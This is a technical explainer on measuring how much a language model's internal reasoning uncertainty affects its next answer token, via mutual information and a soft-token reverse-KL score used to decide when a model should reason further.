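# Mutual information between a language model's latent state and its next answer token as a measure of how much internal uncertainty matters

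## Latent states, next-token distributions and the quantities that compare them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (usually a word or part of a word), given the text so far. People who want to know when to trust a model's answer often ask how uncertain the model is, which can mean several things. The probabilities may be spread over many possible next tokens. Or the uncertainty may arise earlier, in the model's internal state, for example between two methods of solving a problem that both lead to the same next token. *CopT* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a score that counts this internal uncertainty only as far as it affects the next token. Under one strong assumption, the score's expected value is the mutual information I(S;A) between the model's unresolved internal state S and the next token A of its answer.

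### From text to a next-token distribution

Before a model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary.

Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model learned in training. The embeddings form a matrix E with one row per token, and E(v) is the row for token v. After looking up the embeddings of its input tokens, the model works only with vectors.

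The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. In a transformer, the most common design, each block makes two additions to the vector at every position. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. The vector at any depth is therefore a running sum of the blocks' additions, which *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) and much other work call the residual stream. These intermediate vectors are called hidden activations.

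After the last block, an output matrix converts the final activation vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To produce text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The draw is the only random step in ordinary use.

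### Soft tokens and continuous inputs

Suppose the next-token distribution gives 60% to "factor" and 40% to "expand", and the model samples "factor". The next input is then the embedding of "factor", which contains no trace of the 40% given to "expand". Attention can still reach the activations at earlier positions, so *CoTS* (2026) slightly overstates the loss when it describes this as immediately discarding the alternative lines of reasoning.

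A soft token keeps them. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, skip the draw and feed the model an average of all token embeddings, weighted by the next-token probabilities p:

e = Σ_v p(v) E(v)

In the example, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "factor" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "expand". *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning* (2026) points out that this vector corresponds to no single token in the vocabulary. In practice, Zhang and colleagues first drop the improbable candidates and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

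Models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. With continuous inputs, soft tokens replace the words of those steps, and only the final answer appears as ordinary text. Some systems bypass the vocabulary. *Lapras* (2026), on language models for time series, maps the last hidden activation straight back to the input. Zhang and colleagues argue that this works badly in models above about seven billion parameters, where input embeddings and final activations usually occupy different spaces. An off-the-shelf model was not trained on blends like soft tokens, and using them repeatedly can make its text unstable or repetitive. *CoTS* therefore mixes the soft token with the embedding of a sampled token. Shi and colleagues let the model write in ordinary tokens and use soft tokens only to check the result.

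### Entropy, conditional entropy, divergence and mutual information

Take a question whose next answer token can only be "7" or "9". With logarithms to base 2, all four quantities below come out in bits. (Papers that use natural logarithms report nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

**Entropy** is the average surprise at the outcome:

H(A) = −Σ_a P(a) log₂ P(a)

If "7" and "9" are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If "7" has a probability of 90% and "9" has 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if "7" is certain, it is zero.

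**Conditional entropy** is the average surprise that remains once one learns the value of a second variable S:

H(A|S) = Σ_s P(s) H(A|S=s)

Let S be the method the model follows, chosen from two that are equally likely. One gives "7" with 90% probability and the other gives "9" with 90%. The answer token A has an entropy of 0.47 bits under either method, so H(A|S) is also 0.47 bits.

**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** is the average extra surprise for an observer who expects distribution Q while the tokens come from P:

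D(P‖Q) = Σ_a P(a) log₂ [P(a)/Q(a)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions depends on their order. If P gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and Q gives each 0.5, then D(P‖Q) is 0.53 bits and D(Q‖P) is 0.74 bits. Much of the literature fixes the order by calling one distribution the teacher and the other the student. *Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) follows the usual convention, in which D(teacher‖student) is the forward divergence and D(student‖teacher) is the reverse. Shi and colleagues treat the model with ordinary inputs as the student and the same model with soft-token inputs as the teacher, which is why they call their divergence "reverse KL".

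**Mutual information** is the number of bits by which learning S reduces the uncertainty about A:

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

In the two-method example the overall odds are even, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. This equals the divergence just computed because mutual information is also the average KL divergence of each method's distribution from the overall distribution. Mutual information is zero exactly when S and A are independent, and it cannot exceed H(S) or H(A).

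### A model on one of three routes

Shi and colleagues use five symbols, and a slightly larger example shows what each one means. A model is partway through a word problem and may have been setting up an equation, working backwards from the total, or trying out numbers. The next answer token is again "7" or "9".

The latent state S is the route, with possible values s₁, s₂ and s₃. It is an unresolved alternative, which is a different thing from an activation vector. The state weights w are the probabilities of the routes, here 50%, 25% and 25%. For each route s there is a state-conditioned distribution P_s, the next-token distribution the model would give if committed to that route. Let the first two routes give "7" with 90% probability and let the third give "9" with 90%. The mixture distribution P-bar averages these with the weights:

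P-bar(a) = Σ_s w(s) P_s(a)

It gives "7" a probability of 70%. A is the answer token the model emits. All these quantities are defined for a given prompt and the text produced so far.

The entropy of the route, H(S), is 1.5 bits. The entropy of the token under P-bar is 0.88 bits, of which 0.47 would remain if the route were known, so I(S;A) is 0.41 bits. In the divergence form, P_s diverges from P-bar by 0.17 bits for each of the first two routes and by 1.15 bits for the third. The third route therefore contributes about 70% of the total, although it has only a quarter of the weight.

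If the third route also gives "7" with 90% probability, the uncertainty about the route, H(S), is still 1.5 bits. The output entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and I(S;A) is zero because the token no longer carries any information about the route. Three reasonable measures of "the model's uncertainty" therefore give 1.5, 0.47 and 0 bits for the same model at the same moment.

P-bar is an average calculated directly from its definition. The same averaging applies whenever someone predicts from partial information. For example, *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of transformers in stochastic games, derives the probabilities of the next observation as a linear function of the probabilities assigned to the hidden situations. Shi and colleagues assume that a real network given a blend of inputs outputs the matching blend of predictions, but whether it does is an empirical question.

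### Where the probabilities over states come from

The example stipulated the weights w. Defining them for a real model is harder, because the prompt and the network's trained parameters determine the hidden activations, apart from rounding. If S were the activation vector itself, one vector would have probability one, so H(S) and I(S;A) would both be zero for every prompt and every model.

A related problem arose in earlier work that measured the mutual information between a network's input and one of its hidden layers, over a whole dataset, and reported that it fell during training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that in a deterministic network with strictly monotone activation functions, the true value is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones, so it cannot fall. The reported changes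 came from rounding the activations into bins. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated such a measurement on 4,096 inputs with ever finer bins, the curves settled at the entropy of the input, which is ln 4,096, or about 8.3 nats. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) calls the estimation problem ill-posed for deterministic networks because the result depends largely on the properties of the chosen estimator.

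That work concerned many inputs, but with one fixed prompt the randomness also has to enter somewhere, and where it enters affects the mutual information. Researchers use four sources of randomness for language models.

**Alternatives dropped in sampling.** Each time the program draws a token, it could have drawn another, and the next-token distribution gives the probability of each alternative. This source is the closest to Shi and colleagues' account, in which a prefix of sampled tokens commits the model to one state. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) resampled from individual tokens and found many places where a single token, sometimes a punctuation mark, changed the outcome. In a later version of the method, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) takes every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, generates many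 continuations from each and collects the final answers. On 100 multiple-choice questions and two eight-billion-parameter models, the distribution of answers barely changed along most of the text but shifted abruptly at a few forking points. This source has the advantage that the branch probabilities are known exactly. However, the outcome in these experiments is the final answer, whereas A in I(S;A) is the next token.

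*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) observes that plain soft thinking is effectively deterministic once the output scores are given. A prefix of soft tokens is therefore a fixed set of vectors, not a randomly chosen state, and w is an interpretation of what went into those vectors.

S can be the network that made the prediction, either one of several models or a version of one model with some parts switched off. For a group of separately trained models, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) writes the entropy of the averaged prediction as the mean entropy of the members' predictions plus their mean KL divergence from the average. The KL term is I(S;A) when the models are weighted equally, and is known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). Its size depends on which models are in the group. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues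 found that disagreement shrinks slowly as models grow, and that models disagree less when they share more of their training before branching off. Errors common to all members do not contribute to I(S;A).

Sengupta and colleagues compute the same formula from a single network by switching off random units on each run, a technique called dropout. This takes little compute, but it samples masks (choices of which units to switch off), and these may not represent the networks that the training data would support. Many popular language models also do not include dropout. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, say that the mutual information between the output and the network's weights has no tractable estimator at the scale of language models, and use a variance-based measure instead.

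**Added noise.** Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, add small random numbers to the activations in layers 20 to 32 of Llama-2-7B-chat, which approximates small changes to the network's parameters. They gave the model 1,319 grade-school maths problems and measured how much its final answers varied over ten runs, once with noise alone and once with ordinary token sampling alone. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.58 across problems. Liu and colleagues call that weak, though moderate seems fairer. Many problems still look uncertain under one source of randomness and much less so under the other. Mutual information also depends on the amount of noise. In the noisy networks of Goldfeld and colleagues, it is roughly the logarithm of the number of activation clusters that remain distinguishable at the chosen noise level.

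**Beliefs read off by a probe.** A probe is a small model, often a linear regression, that researchers train to predict some quantity from the activations. Determinism is not a problem for a probe, because one fixed vector can encode a whole set of probabilities. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a language model's internal state as an implicit belief about the structures that might underlie the prompt. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from artificial processes whose hidden states they knew, and recovered the correct probabilities over those states by linear regression. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text. A probe may also find a w that the output does not depend on. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their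 Beliefs Allow* (2026), a belief remained decodable in upper layers where editing it no longer steered the model's recommendation.

The choice of S can determine the result. In the three-route example, I(S;A) is 0.41 bits if S is the route that sampling selected. If S is instead one of five retrained copies of the model, and all five give "7" a probability of 70%, I(S;A) is zero. Both figures are correct, but neither means much unless we know what S ranges over and how its probabilities arose.

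Researchers disagree about which quantity to measure. Shi and colleagues hold that uncertainty over states matters only as far as it changes the next answer token, so I(S;A) is the right measure. Others consider the entropy of the output a better signal, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues rely on it when they end a model's reasoning after several low-entropy steps in a row. A third view is that researchers should measure the internal state itself. *U-Space* (2026) objects that output-side measures do not reveal how a model represents uncertainty internally. Such measures can also miss differences between states of belief that lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the text after it.

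## The view that only uncertainty which changes the answer matters

Suppose a user asks a model for 2 + 3 + 4, and the model is equally likely to add the 2 and the 3 first or the 3 and the 4 first. The uncertainty over latent states, H(S), is one bit, but both orders give "9", so reasoning further because of that uncertainty would use more tokens to reach the same answer. Shi and colleagues designed CopT to cut unnecessary reasoning. The model drafts an answer first and reasons further only if the draft's score exceeds a threshold. A useful score should therefore stay low when the model is uncertain only about the order of addition, and rise when it is uncertain between "9" and "8". The reverse-KL score has this property if its expected value is I(S;A). The argument for I(S;A) uses an old idea about the value of information and a theorem with a very short proof.

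### What knowing the state is worth

A doctor who would prescribe the same drug for either of two infections gains nothing from a test that distinguishes them, however unsure she is which one the patient has. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, trace the general version to the statistician Morris DeGroot, who in 1962 defined a measure equivalent to the loss that a piece of information saves. For the answer token A and the state S, it is:

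C = min_x E[loss(A, x)] − E[min_x E[loss(A, x) | S]]

The first term is the smallest expected loss possible with one fixed choice x. The second is the smallest expected loss when the choice may depend on S. If one choice is best for every value of S, the two terms are equal and C is zero, even when S is very uncertain.

The size of C depends on the loss function. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and "7" has a probability of 90% in one and 60% in the other. Someone who has to name the token, and loses a point for a wrong guess, should say "7" in either state, so knowing the state does not reduce her average loss. If she instead has to assign a probability to every token, and loses the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the one that comes up, she should give "7" 90% or 60% when she knows the state and 75% when she does not. Knowing the state then lowers her average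 loss by 0.09 bits. Under this logarithmic loss, the reduction always equals the mutual information, as *On Experiments* (2025) derives, because the smallest achievable average loss is H(A) without the state and H(A|S) with it.

Jiao and colleagues give a reason to prefer the logarithmic loss. They require that recoding A without losing information about S must not increase the benefit of knowing S. They prove that if A has at least three possible values, mutual information is the only measure of the form C that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor.

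Squared error, for example, fails this requirement. Suppose A can be "7", "seven" or "8", and there are two equally likely states. The two spellings of seven have a combined probability of 80% in one state and 20% in the other, split evenly between them. Knowing the state reduces the expected squared error by 0.135. Merging "7" and "seven" loses no information about the state, yet the reduction rises to 0.18. The mutual information is 0.28 bits before and after. If A has only two possible values, the requirement is much weaker, and many measures satisfy it, including the variance-based kind that Grünefeld and colleagues use. A language model's vocabulary has many thousands of entries, so the stricter result applies.

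This is good support for I(S;A) as a measure of how much the state matters for predicting A, but it does not show that everyone must care about the whole distribution of A. A user who sees only the most probable token may reasonably prefer the guessing game, in which the difference between 90% and 60% does not matter.

Anything computed from the answer token A alone cannot carry more information about the latent state S than A does. This is the data processing inequality, which *On Experiments* derives from a more general theorem. When I(S;A) is zero, a grader or calculator that receives only the token will therefore produce the same distribution of results whichever state the model was in. The inequality does not apply to the model's following token in this way, because the model still has its activations when it writes that token. People who want to measure the internal state directly base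 their argument on this exception.

### From the score to the mutual information

The theorem concerns a single answer position, with the prompt and the preceding text held fixed. The model commits to a state S, which has probability w(S), and then emits a token A drawn from P_S. The score for that token is the difference between two log-probabilities:

κ(S, A) = log P_S(A) − log P-bar(A)

Running a model with ordinary tokens in its input gives the first term, and, under the mixture assumption, running it with soft tokens gives the second.

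To find the expected score, average over the states and then over the tokens each state can produce:

E[κ] = Σ_s w(s) Σ_a P_s(a) [log P_s(a) − log P-bar(a)]

The inner sum is the definition of the KL divergence of P_s from P-bar, which gives:

E[κ] = Σ_s w(s) D(P_s‖P-bar)

It remains to show that this is the mutual information. The joint probability of state s and token a is w(s)P_s(a), and summing it over the states gives P-bar(a) as the overall probability of the token. Mutual information is the average logarithm of the joint probability divided by the product of the separate probabilities. Here that ratio is w(s)P_s(a) / [w(s)P-bar(a)]. The weights cancel, which leaves P_s(a)/P-bar(a), the same ratio as in the score. Therefore:

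E[κ] = Σ_s w(s) D(P_s‖P-bar) = I(S;A)

The equality holds on average but can fail badly for a single draft. In the three-route example above, P-bar gives "9" a probability of 30%, while the equation route gives it only 10%. A draft that follows the equation route and emits "9" therefore scores log₂(0.1/0.3), or −1.58 bits, although mutual information is never negative.

The theorem also requires the token to be drawn from P_s, the distribution for the current state. If tokens were drawn from P-bar regardless of the state, the expected score would be minus the weighted sum of D(P-bar‖P_s), which is zero or negative. CopT meets this requirement because the model scores a draft it wrote itself. For a draft of T tokens, Shi and colleagues apply the theorem at each position. If the mixture assumption holds at every position, the expected score is the average of the T values of I(S_t;A_t), each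 conditioned on the text before it.

The weighted sum of divergences is also called the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence. In *Active Learning for Probability Estimation using Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Melville, Yang and colleagues (2005) write it as the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the distributions, and note that it is zero if and only if all the distributions are identical. Uncertainty about the latent state therefore counts as harmless only when all states with positive weight give the same next-token distribution, and agreeing on the most probable token is not enough.

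I(S;A) cannot exceed H(S) or H(A), so a model with three possible states has at most 1.58 bits of answer-relevant uncertainty. If the mixture distribution puts nearly all its probability on one token, I(S;A) must be close to zero, however large H(S) is.

Single scores also have an upper limit. A draft from state s cannot score more than −log w(s), because P-bar(a) includes the term w(s)P_s(a) and so is at least that large. For example, a draft from a state with a weight of 20% can score at most 2.32 bits. High scores can therefore come only from states that the model was unlikely to enter.

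### One set of weights, five outcomes

Suppose the three states now have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The uncertainty over the states, H(S), stays at 1.485 bits because only the tokens that the states lead to will change.

| What the three states give, in order of weight | H(A), bits | I(S;A), bits |
|---|---|---|
| "7" with 90% and "8" with 10%, in every state | 0.469 | 0 |
| "7" with 90%, 88% and 93%, otherwise "8" | 0.469 | 0.0025 |
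| "7" with 90%, 90% and 10%, otherwise "8" | 0.827 | 0.358 |
| "7", "7" and "8", each with certainty | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| "7", "8" and "9", each with certainty | 1.485 | 1.485 |

In the first row, all the uncertainty over states is harmless because the three states give identical distributions. P-bar is the average of these distributions, so it equals each of them, and the two log-probabilities in the score cancel for every token. The score is therefore exactly zero on every draft, not just on average, and would remain zero with any number of states that shared this distribution.

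Real states will seldom agree exactly. For near-agreement, as in the second row, Shi and colleagues prove a stability bound. For any fixed distribution P\*:

I(S;A) ≤ Σ_s w(s) D(P_s‖P\*)

If every state's answer distribution is within a small divergence ε of a common distribution P\*, then I(S;A) is at most ε. This holds for any number of states and any weights, which is useful because researchers find the weights the hardest part of the theory to determine. In the second row, if P\* is 90% for "7" and 10% for "8", the third state is the farthest from it, at 0.008 bits. I(S;A) is therefore at most 0.008 bits, and its true value is about a third of that. For small differences between states, the mutual information grows roughly with the square of the difference, so halving the gaps in the second row would cut it to about a quarter.

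The fourth row is an example of what Shi and colleagues call the deterministic-token case, in which each state s leads with certainty to one token, g(s). The committed model assigns probability one to its token, so the first logarithm in the score is zero and the score reduces to −log ρ(g(S)), where ρ(a) is the total weight of the states that lead to token a. The average score is the entropy of the token, H(g(S)).

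Here the states that lead to "7" have a total weight of 0.8. A draft that answers "7" scores −log₂ 0.8, or 0.322 bits, and one that answers "8" scores −log₂ 0.2, or 2.322 bits. The average, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.722 bits. The other 0.76 bits of H(S) come from the choice between the first two states, which cannot be told apart from the token because both lead to "7".

If the score were used as an alarm with a threshold of 1 bit, CopT would accept every draft that answers "7" and send every draft that answers "8" back for more reasoning. This works well if the answer with more weight behind it is usually correct, but the theorem doesn't imply that it is. If the right answer is "8", CopT would accept the wrong drafts and send back the correct ones.

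The third row has the same two-against-one split as the fourth, but each state gives its less likely token 10% of the time. The output entropy rises from 0.722 to 0.827 bits, while the mutual information falls by half. A "7" is weaker evidence about the state because the third state sometimes produces it too. In the last row each state always produces its own distinct token, so I(S;A) equals H(S) and all the uncertainty over states is answer-relevant.

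### Comparing against a distribution other than the average

The stability bound comes from an exact identity. Take any reference distribution Q in place of P-bar, and add and subtract log P-bar(a) inside the weighted sum of divergences. The sum splits in two:

Σ_s w(s) D(P_s‖Q) = I(S;A) + D(P-bar‖Q)

The last term is never negative, which proves the bound. It is zero only if Q equals P-bar, so the average is the best single forecast for someone who does not know the state. I(S;A) is the loss that remains even with this forecast.

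For CopT, the identity also shows exactly how much a failed mixture assumption adds to the expected score. If a model with soft tokens in its input outputs some Q other than P-bar, the expected score is I(S;A) plus D(P-bar‖Q), so the error can only raise it. Suppose all three states give "7" a probability of 90%, but the model with soft tokens gives it 70%. The states agree completely, so I(S;A) is zero, yet the expected score is 0.17 bits. A high score may therefore mean only that soft tokens disturb the model. A low expected score is easier to interpret, because I(S;A) can't be higher than the expected score whether or not the assumption holds, provided that the states and weights describe how the drafts arise.

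Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, derive the same identity from a training problem. In on-policy self-distillation, a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that sees extra information, such as a reference solution. The copy's predictions vary with the extra information, but the learner has to make a single prediction without seeing it. The learner's average loss is the mutual information between the extra information and the next token, plus the divergence of the copy's average prediction from the learner's. Training can remove the divergence but not the mutual information.

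Nguyen and colleagues call this a result about forward KL, while Shi and colleagues call it reverse KL. The formulas agree because both put the distribution that depends on the hidden variable first, and only the choice of teacher and student differs. If the arguments were swapped, the best reference would be a normalised geometric mean of the distributions, and the remaining loss would no longer be the mutual information. In the fourth row of the table, that loss would be infinite for every Q, because every Q gives some probability to a token that at least one state rules out.

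Two of the paper's counterexamples limit what mutual information can show. In the first, a random style bit decides between two wordings that are equally good for the task. The mutual information between the bit and the output is positive, even though the choice doesn't affect the quality of the answer. If the bit chooses between "7" and "seven" with even odds, I(S;A) is one bit, the same as for an even choice between a right answer and a wrong one. This is because the theorem defines a changed answer as a changed token. In the second, all contexts lead to the same uninformative prediction, and the mutual information is zero. A value of zero can therefore mean that every state leads to the same guess.

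### Disagreement as a measure before CopT

The formula was used for a long time, mostly in active learning, before anyone applied it to reasoning states. In active learning, a program chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next. One approach trains a committee of classifiers and picks the examples on which they disagree. McCallum and Nigam (1998), in *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, measured disagreement as the average KL divergence of each member's prediction from the committee's average prediction. Their improved method needed less than two-thirds as many labelled documents as earlier committee methods.

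Melville and colleagues tested the same measure with 15 classifiers, each trained on a different resampling of the data. On ten of twelve two-class data sets, choosing examples by Jensen–Shannon divergence gave a significantly lower squared error than choosing them at random, and it was never significantly worse. Their comparison with a simpler measure, the gap in probability between the two most probable classes, is more relevant to the choice of loss function. Earlier work by two of them had found that the gap generally worked better when the goal was to name the right class, but the divergence did significantly better when the goal was accurate probabilities. This fits the two games described above, in which information that doesn't help in guessing a token can still improve a forecast of its probability.

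Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, replaced the committee with a probability distribution over all settings of a model's parameters. They wanted the example whose label would reduce the uncertainty about the parameters the most. Computing that directly requires the entropy of the parameters, which is usually intractable and becomes poorly defined when there are infinitely many of them, as in the Gaussian process classifiers that they studied. But the expected reduction is the mutual information between parameters and label, and mutual information is symmetric. They could therefore compute it from the entropy of the label:

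I(θ; y) = H(y) − E_θ[H(y|θ)]

This is the BALD measure mentioned earlier, where θ stands for the parameters and y for the label, given the input and the data seen so far. For a yes-or-no label, both terms are entropies of a two-valued variable.

BALD is high when the prediction averaged over parameter settings is uncertain but each setting's own prediction is confident. Two inputs can both have an output entropy of 1 bit and still differ in BALD. If every setting gives "yes" a probability of 50%, BALD is zero. If half the settings give "yes" 99% and the other half give it 1%, BALD is 0.92 bits. Houlsby and colleagues point out that a learner that seeks only high output entropy can keep requesting labels for inputs whose labels are inherently noisy, and so learn little from them.

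The measure can also be extended to cases in which only some parameters matter. The extended version first averages the predictions over the other parameters, called nuisance parameters, and then measures disagreement among the settings of the parameters of interest. Uncertainty about a nuisance parameter therefore no longer counts in its own right.

*Deep State Space Models for Unconditional Word Generation* (Schmidt and Hofmann, 2018) is a closer precursor in text generation. Schmidt and Hofmann trained a network to spell English words one letter at a time, without feeding its earlier letters back into it. At each step, the network combines a vector of random noise with its previous hidden vector and outputs a distribution over letters. Any decision about which word to spell has to come from the noise. To check that the network used the noise, they measured the mutual information between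 the current noise vector and the current letter, given the previous hidden vector. This would be zero if the noise had no effect on the letters.

The researchers wanted a high value because a network that ignores its noise cannot plan varied words. In one version of the model, an improved training procedure raised the average mutual information by more than 40% and also improved the model's fit to held-out words. The mutual information was highest for the first letters and then declined, presumably because those letters determine much of the rest.

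### The change CopT made

Shi and colleagues kept the formula and changed what the hidden variable stands for.

| Work | Hidden variable | Output | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houlsby and colleagues | Model parameters | Label of an input | The label is worth obtaining |
| Schmidt and Hofmann | Injected noise | Next letter | The noise affects the spelling |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Extra information in training | Next token | The learner cannot fully match the teacher |
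| Shi and colleagues | Unresolved reasoning state | Next answer token | The draft may need more reasoning |

I(θ;y) is intractable for a large language model, but the new choice of S makes the mutual information tractable if the mixture assumption holds. CopT keeps the parameters fixed, so it doesn't need a distribution over billions of them. It needs only two log-probabilities per token and no second model.

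A drawback of this approach is that the theorem behind CopT assumes a set of states with weights w and doesn't specify where they come from. In Bayesian statistics, the probabilities over θ follow, at least in principle, from a prior and the training data. In the spelling model, the noise has a known distribution because Schmidt and Hofmann generated it.

In the standard decomposition that Grünefeld and colleagues describe, I(θ;y) is epistemic uncertainty, which reflects how well the training data inform the model about a prediction. The rest is aleatoric uncertainty, which no further training could remove. CopT's quantity, I(S;A), belongs to the aleatoric part here because it exists even when the parameters are known exactly. For a model with fixed parameters, the entropy of the answer token's state-averaged distribution is the sum of I(S;A) and H(A|S), the randomness left within each state.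 The label "irreducible" fits I(S;A) poorly, however, because further reasoning may reveal which of the model's candidate methods was wrong, and CopT relies on this possibility whenever it sends a draft back.

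## How the measure is estimated in a running model, and how it performed

The theorem concerns an average over all the drafts a model might write, but CopT has to decide what to do with one draft.

### Drafting, scoring and deciding

Reasoning models such as Qwen3, an open-weight family from Alibaba, normally write a long passage of thinking between two special markers before they answer. CopT inserts the closing marker at the start, so the model begins its answer immediately. This draft answer may still contain some working. CopT cuts the draft off at 1,024 tokens because the model occasionally repeats itself on hard problems.

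While the model writes, the program stores the probability the model gave each token and the soft token for that position. When the draft is complete, the program replaces the draft tokens with the soft tokens, leaves the question unchanged and runs the model again. This run generates no text and its inputs all exist already, so the model can process every position in parallel, and Shi and colleagues describe the overhead as small. The program then looks up the probability the model now gives each token of the original draft.

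The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, averaged over the T tokens of the draft:

κ = (1/T) Σ_t [log p(a_t | q, a_<t) − log p(a_t | q, e_<t)]

Here q is the question, a_<t is the discrete prefix (the draft's ordinary tokens before position t), and e_<t is the continuous prefix (the soft tokens at the same positions).

If κ does not exceed a threshold τ_a, CopT returns the draft as its answer. Otherwise it adds the marker that opens a thinking passage, and the model reasons at length before answering again. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the model think more often.

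Suppose a draft reads "Working backwards gives 7", with one token per word, and the two runs give these probabilities:

| Token | After ordinary tokens | After soft tokens | Log-ratio, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| backwards | 95% | 60% | 0.46 |
| gives | 80% | 78% | 0.03 |
| 7 | 90% | 45% | 0.69 |

The average is 0.29 nats, so CopT would narrowly accept this draft at a threshold of 0.3, which Shi and colleagues used on one benchmark. The answer itself has a log-ratio of 0.69, but the other three tokens lower the average. A good part of the total comes from "backwards", which is much more likely after "Working" than after a blend of possible opening words.

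### What the latent state is in this procedure

At each position, the latent state S represents the choices the model made earlier in the draft, and the soft tokens carry the alternatives it dropped. The first token has no draft before it, so both runs have only the question as input and give the same probability. The log-ratio there is always zero, and a one-token draft therefore always scores zero. In the example, the model gave "Working" a probability of only 40%, but this uncertainty adds nothing to the score at the first position.

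More generally, uncertainty about a token can raise the score only by changing the probabilities of later tokens. Suppose the draft consists of a number in a box. The model is certain to open the box, evenly split between "7" and "9", and certain to close the box after either number. The log-ratio is zero at "7" because no earlier token was in doubt, and zero at the closing bracket because the bracket follows either number. κ is therefore zero even though the model is evenly split between two answers. The estimate is correct, since I(S;A) is also zero at every position when S covers only earlier choices.

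The procedure fits the theorem exactly at the second token. There S is the first token, its weights are the model's own probabilities, and the soft token is the same whichever word the model drew. From the third token on, the soft tokens depend on the draft. If the draft begins with "Working", the soft token for the second position averages only the words that could follow "Working", not those that could have followed "Setting" or "Let". The continuous prefix is therefore not an average over complete alternative drafts. Even if the mixture assumption holds, an average of I(S_t;A_t) over the positions is an idealisation for drafts longer than two tokens.

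### Hiding and showing the draft

A rejected draft may be partly right, but it may also mislead the model if it stays in view. Shi and colleagues use another score, κ_r, to decide when the model can see the draft while it thinks. They divide the thinking into chunks a quarter as long as the draft. After each chunk, the program computes κ_r by replacing that chunk's tokens with soft tokens, keeping the earlier thinking as ordinary tokens, and averaging the log-ratios over the chunk. If κ_r is below a threshold τ_r, the model sees the draft during the next chunk. Otherwise the program hides it, as it does during the first chunk, when there is no score yet.

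The idea is that a chunk is unstable if its tokens lose much of their probability after soft tokens, and that a wrong draft can then mislead the model more easily. I(S;A) offers less support for κ_r than for κ, because the tokens κ_r uses belong to the reasoning. At best, κ_r can measure how much the dropped alternatives affect the next word of the reasoning, which may have no bearing on the answer.

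κ_r is useless when the draft has seven tokens or fewer. Each chunk is then a single token with no soft token before it in the chunk, so κ_r is always zero, and the choice of τ_r alone determines whether the model sees the draft.

### One draft as an estimate of an average

For drafts of a fixed length T, the average of κ over everything the model could write equals 1/T times the KL divergence between the model's ordinary distribution over whole drafts and the distribution from the soft-token run. This holds without the mixture assumption, which is needed only to interpret the divergence as mutual information. Real drafts vary in length, and dividing by each draft's own length makes the equality approximate.

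CopT takes one draft per question, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation because a single draft gives a noisier estimate than an average over several. In the three-route example from the first section, I(S;A) is 0.41 bits, but the score of one token has a standard deviation of 0.93 bits, and one token in ten scores below zero.

They average over the tokens of the draft, which reduces only part of the noise. Suppose the three routes keep the same next-token distributions at every position, and the soft-token run keeps giving their mixture. Over a long draft, the randomness from sampling individual tokens averages out, but the model has still followed only one route. κ then approaches 1.15 bits if that was the third route and 0.17 bits if it was either of the others, but it does not approach 0.41 bits on any draft.

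People who train language models by reinforcement learning have the same problem, since they often need the KL divergence between a model and an earlier version of it. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, suggests adding a term that averages zero but tends to cancel the noise. Let r be the token's probability in the soft-token run divided by its probability in the ordinary run. CopT uses −log r (the estimator that Schulman calls k1), and his alternative is:

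k3 = (r − 1) − log r

The k3 estimate is never negative, because log r cannot exceed r − 1. Schulman tested k1 and k3 on pairs of normal distributions. When the means were a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true divergence, and that of k3 was 1.42 times. When the means were a full standard deviation apart, the two were much closer, at 2 times for k1 and 1.7 times for k3.

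k3 can also do much worse. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared a small model, GPT-2, before and after fine-tuning it to write favourable film reviews. Single-sample estimates with k1 averaged 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.16. With k3 they averaged 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The trouble came from rare reviews to which the original model gave a far higher probability than the tuned one, which make r enormous. The bias came from numerical errors in computing r.

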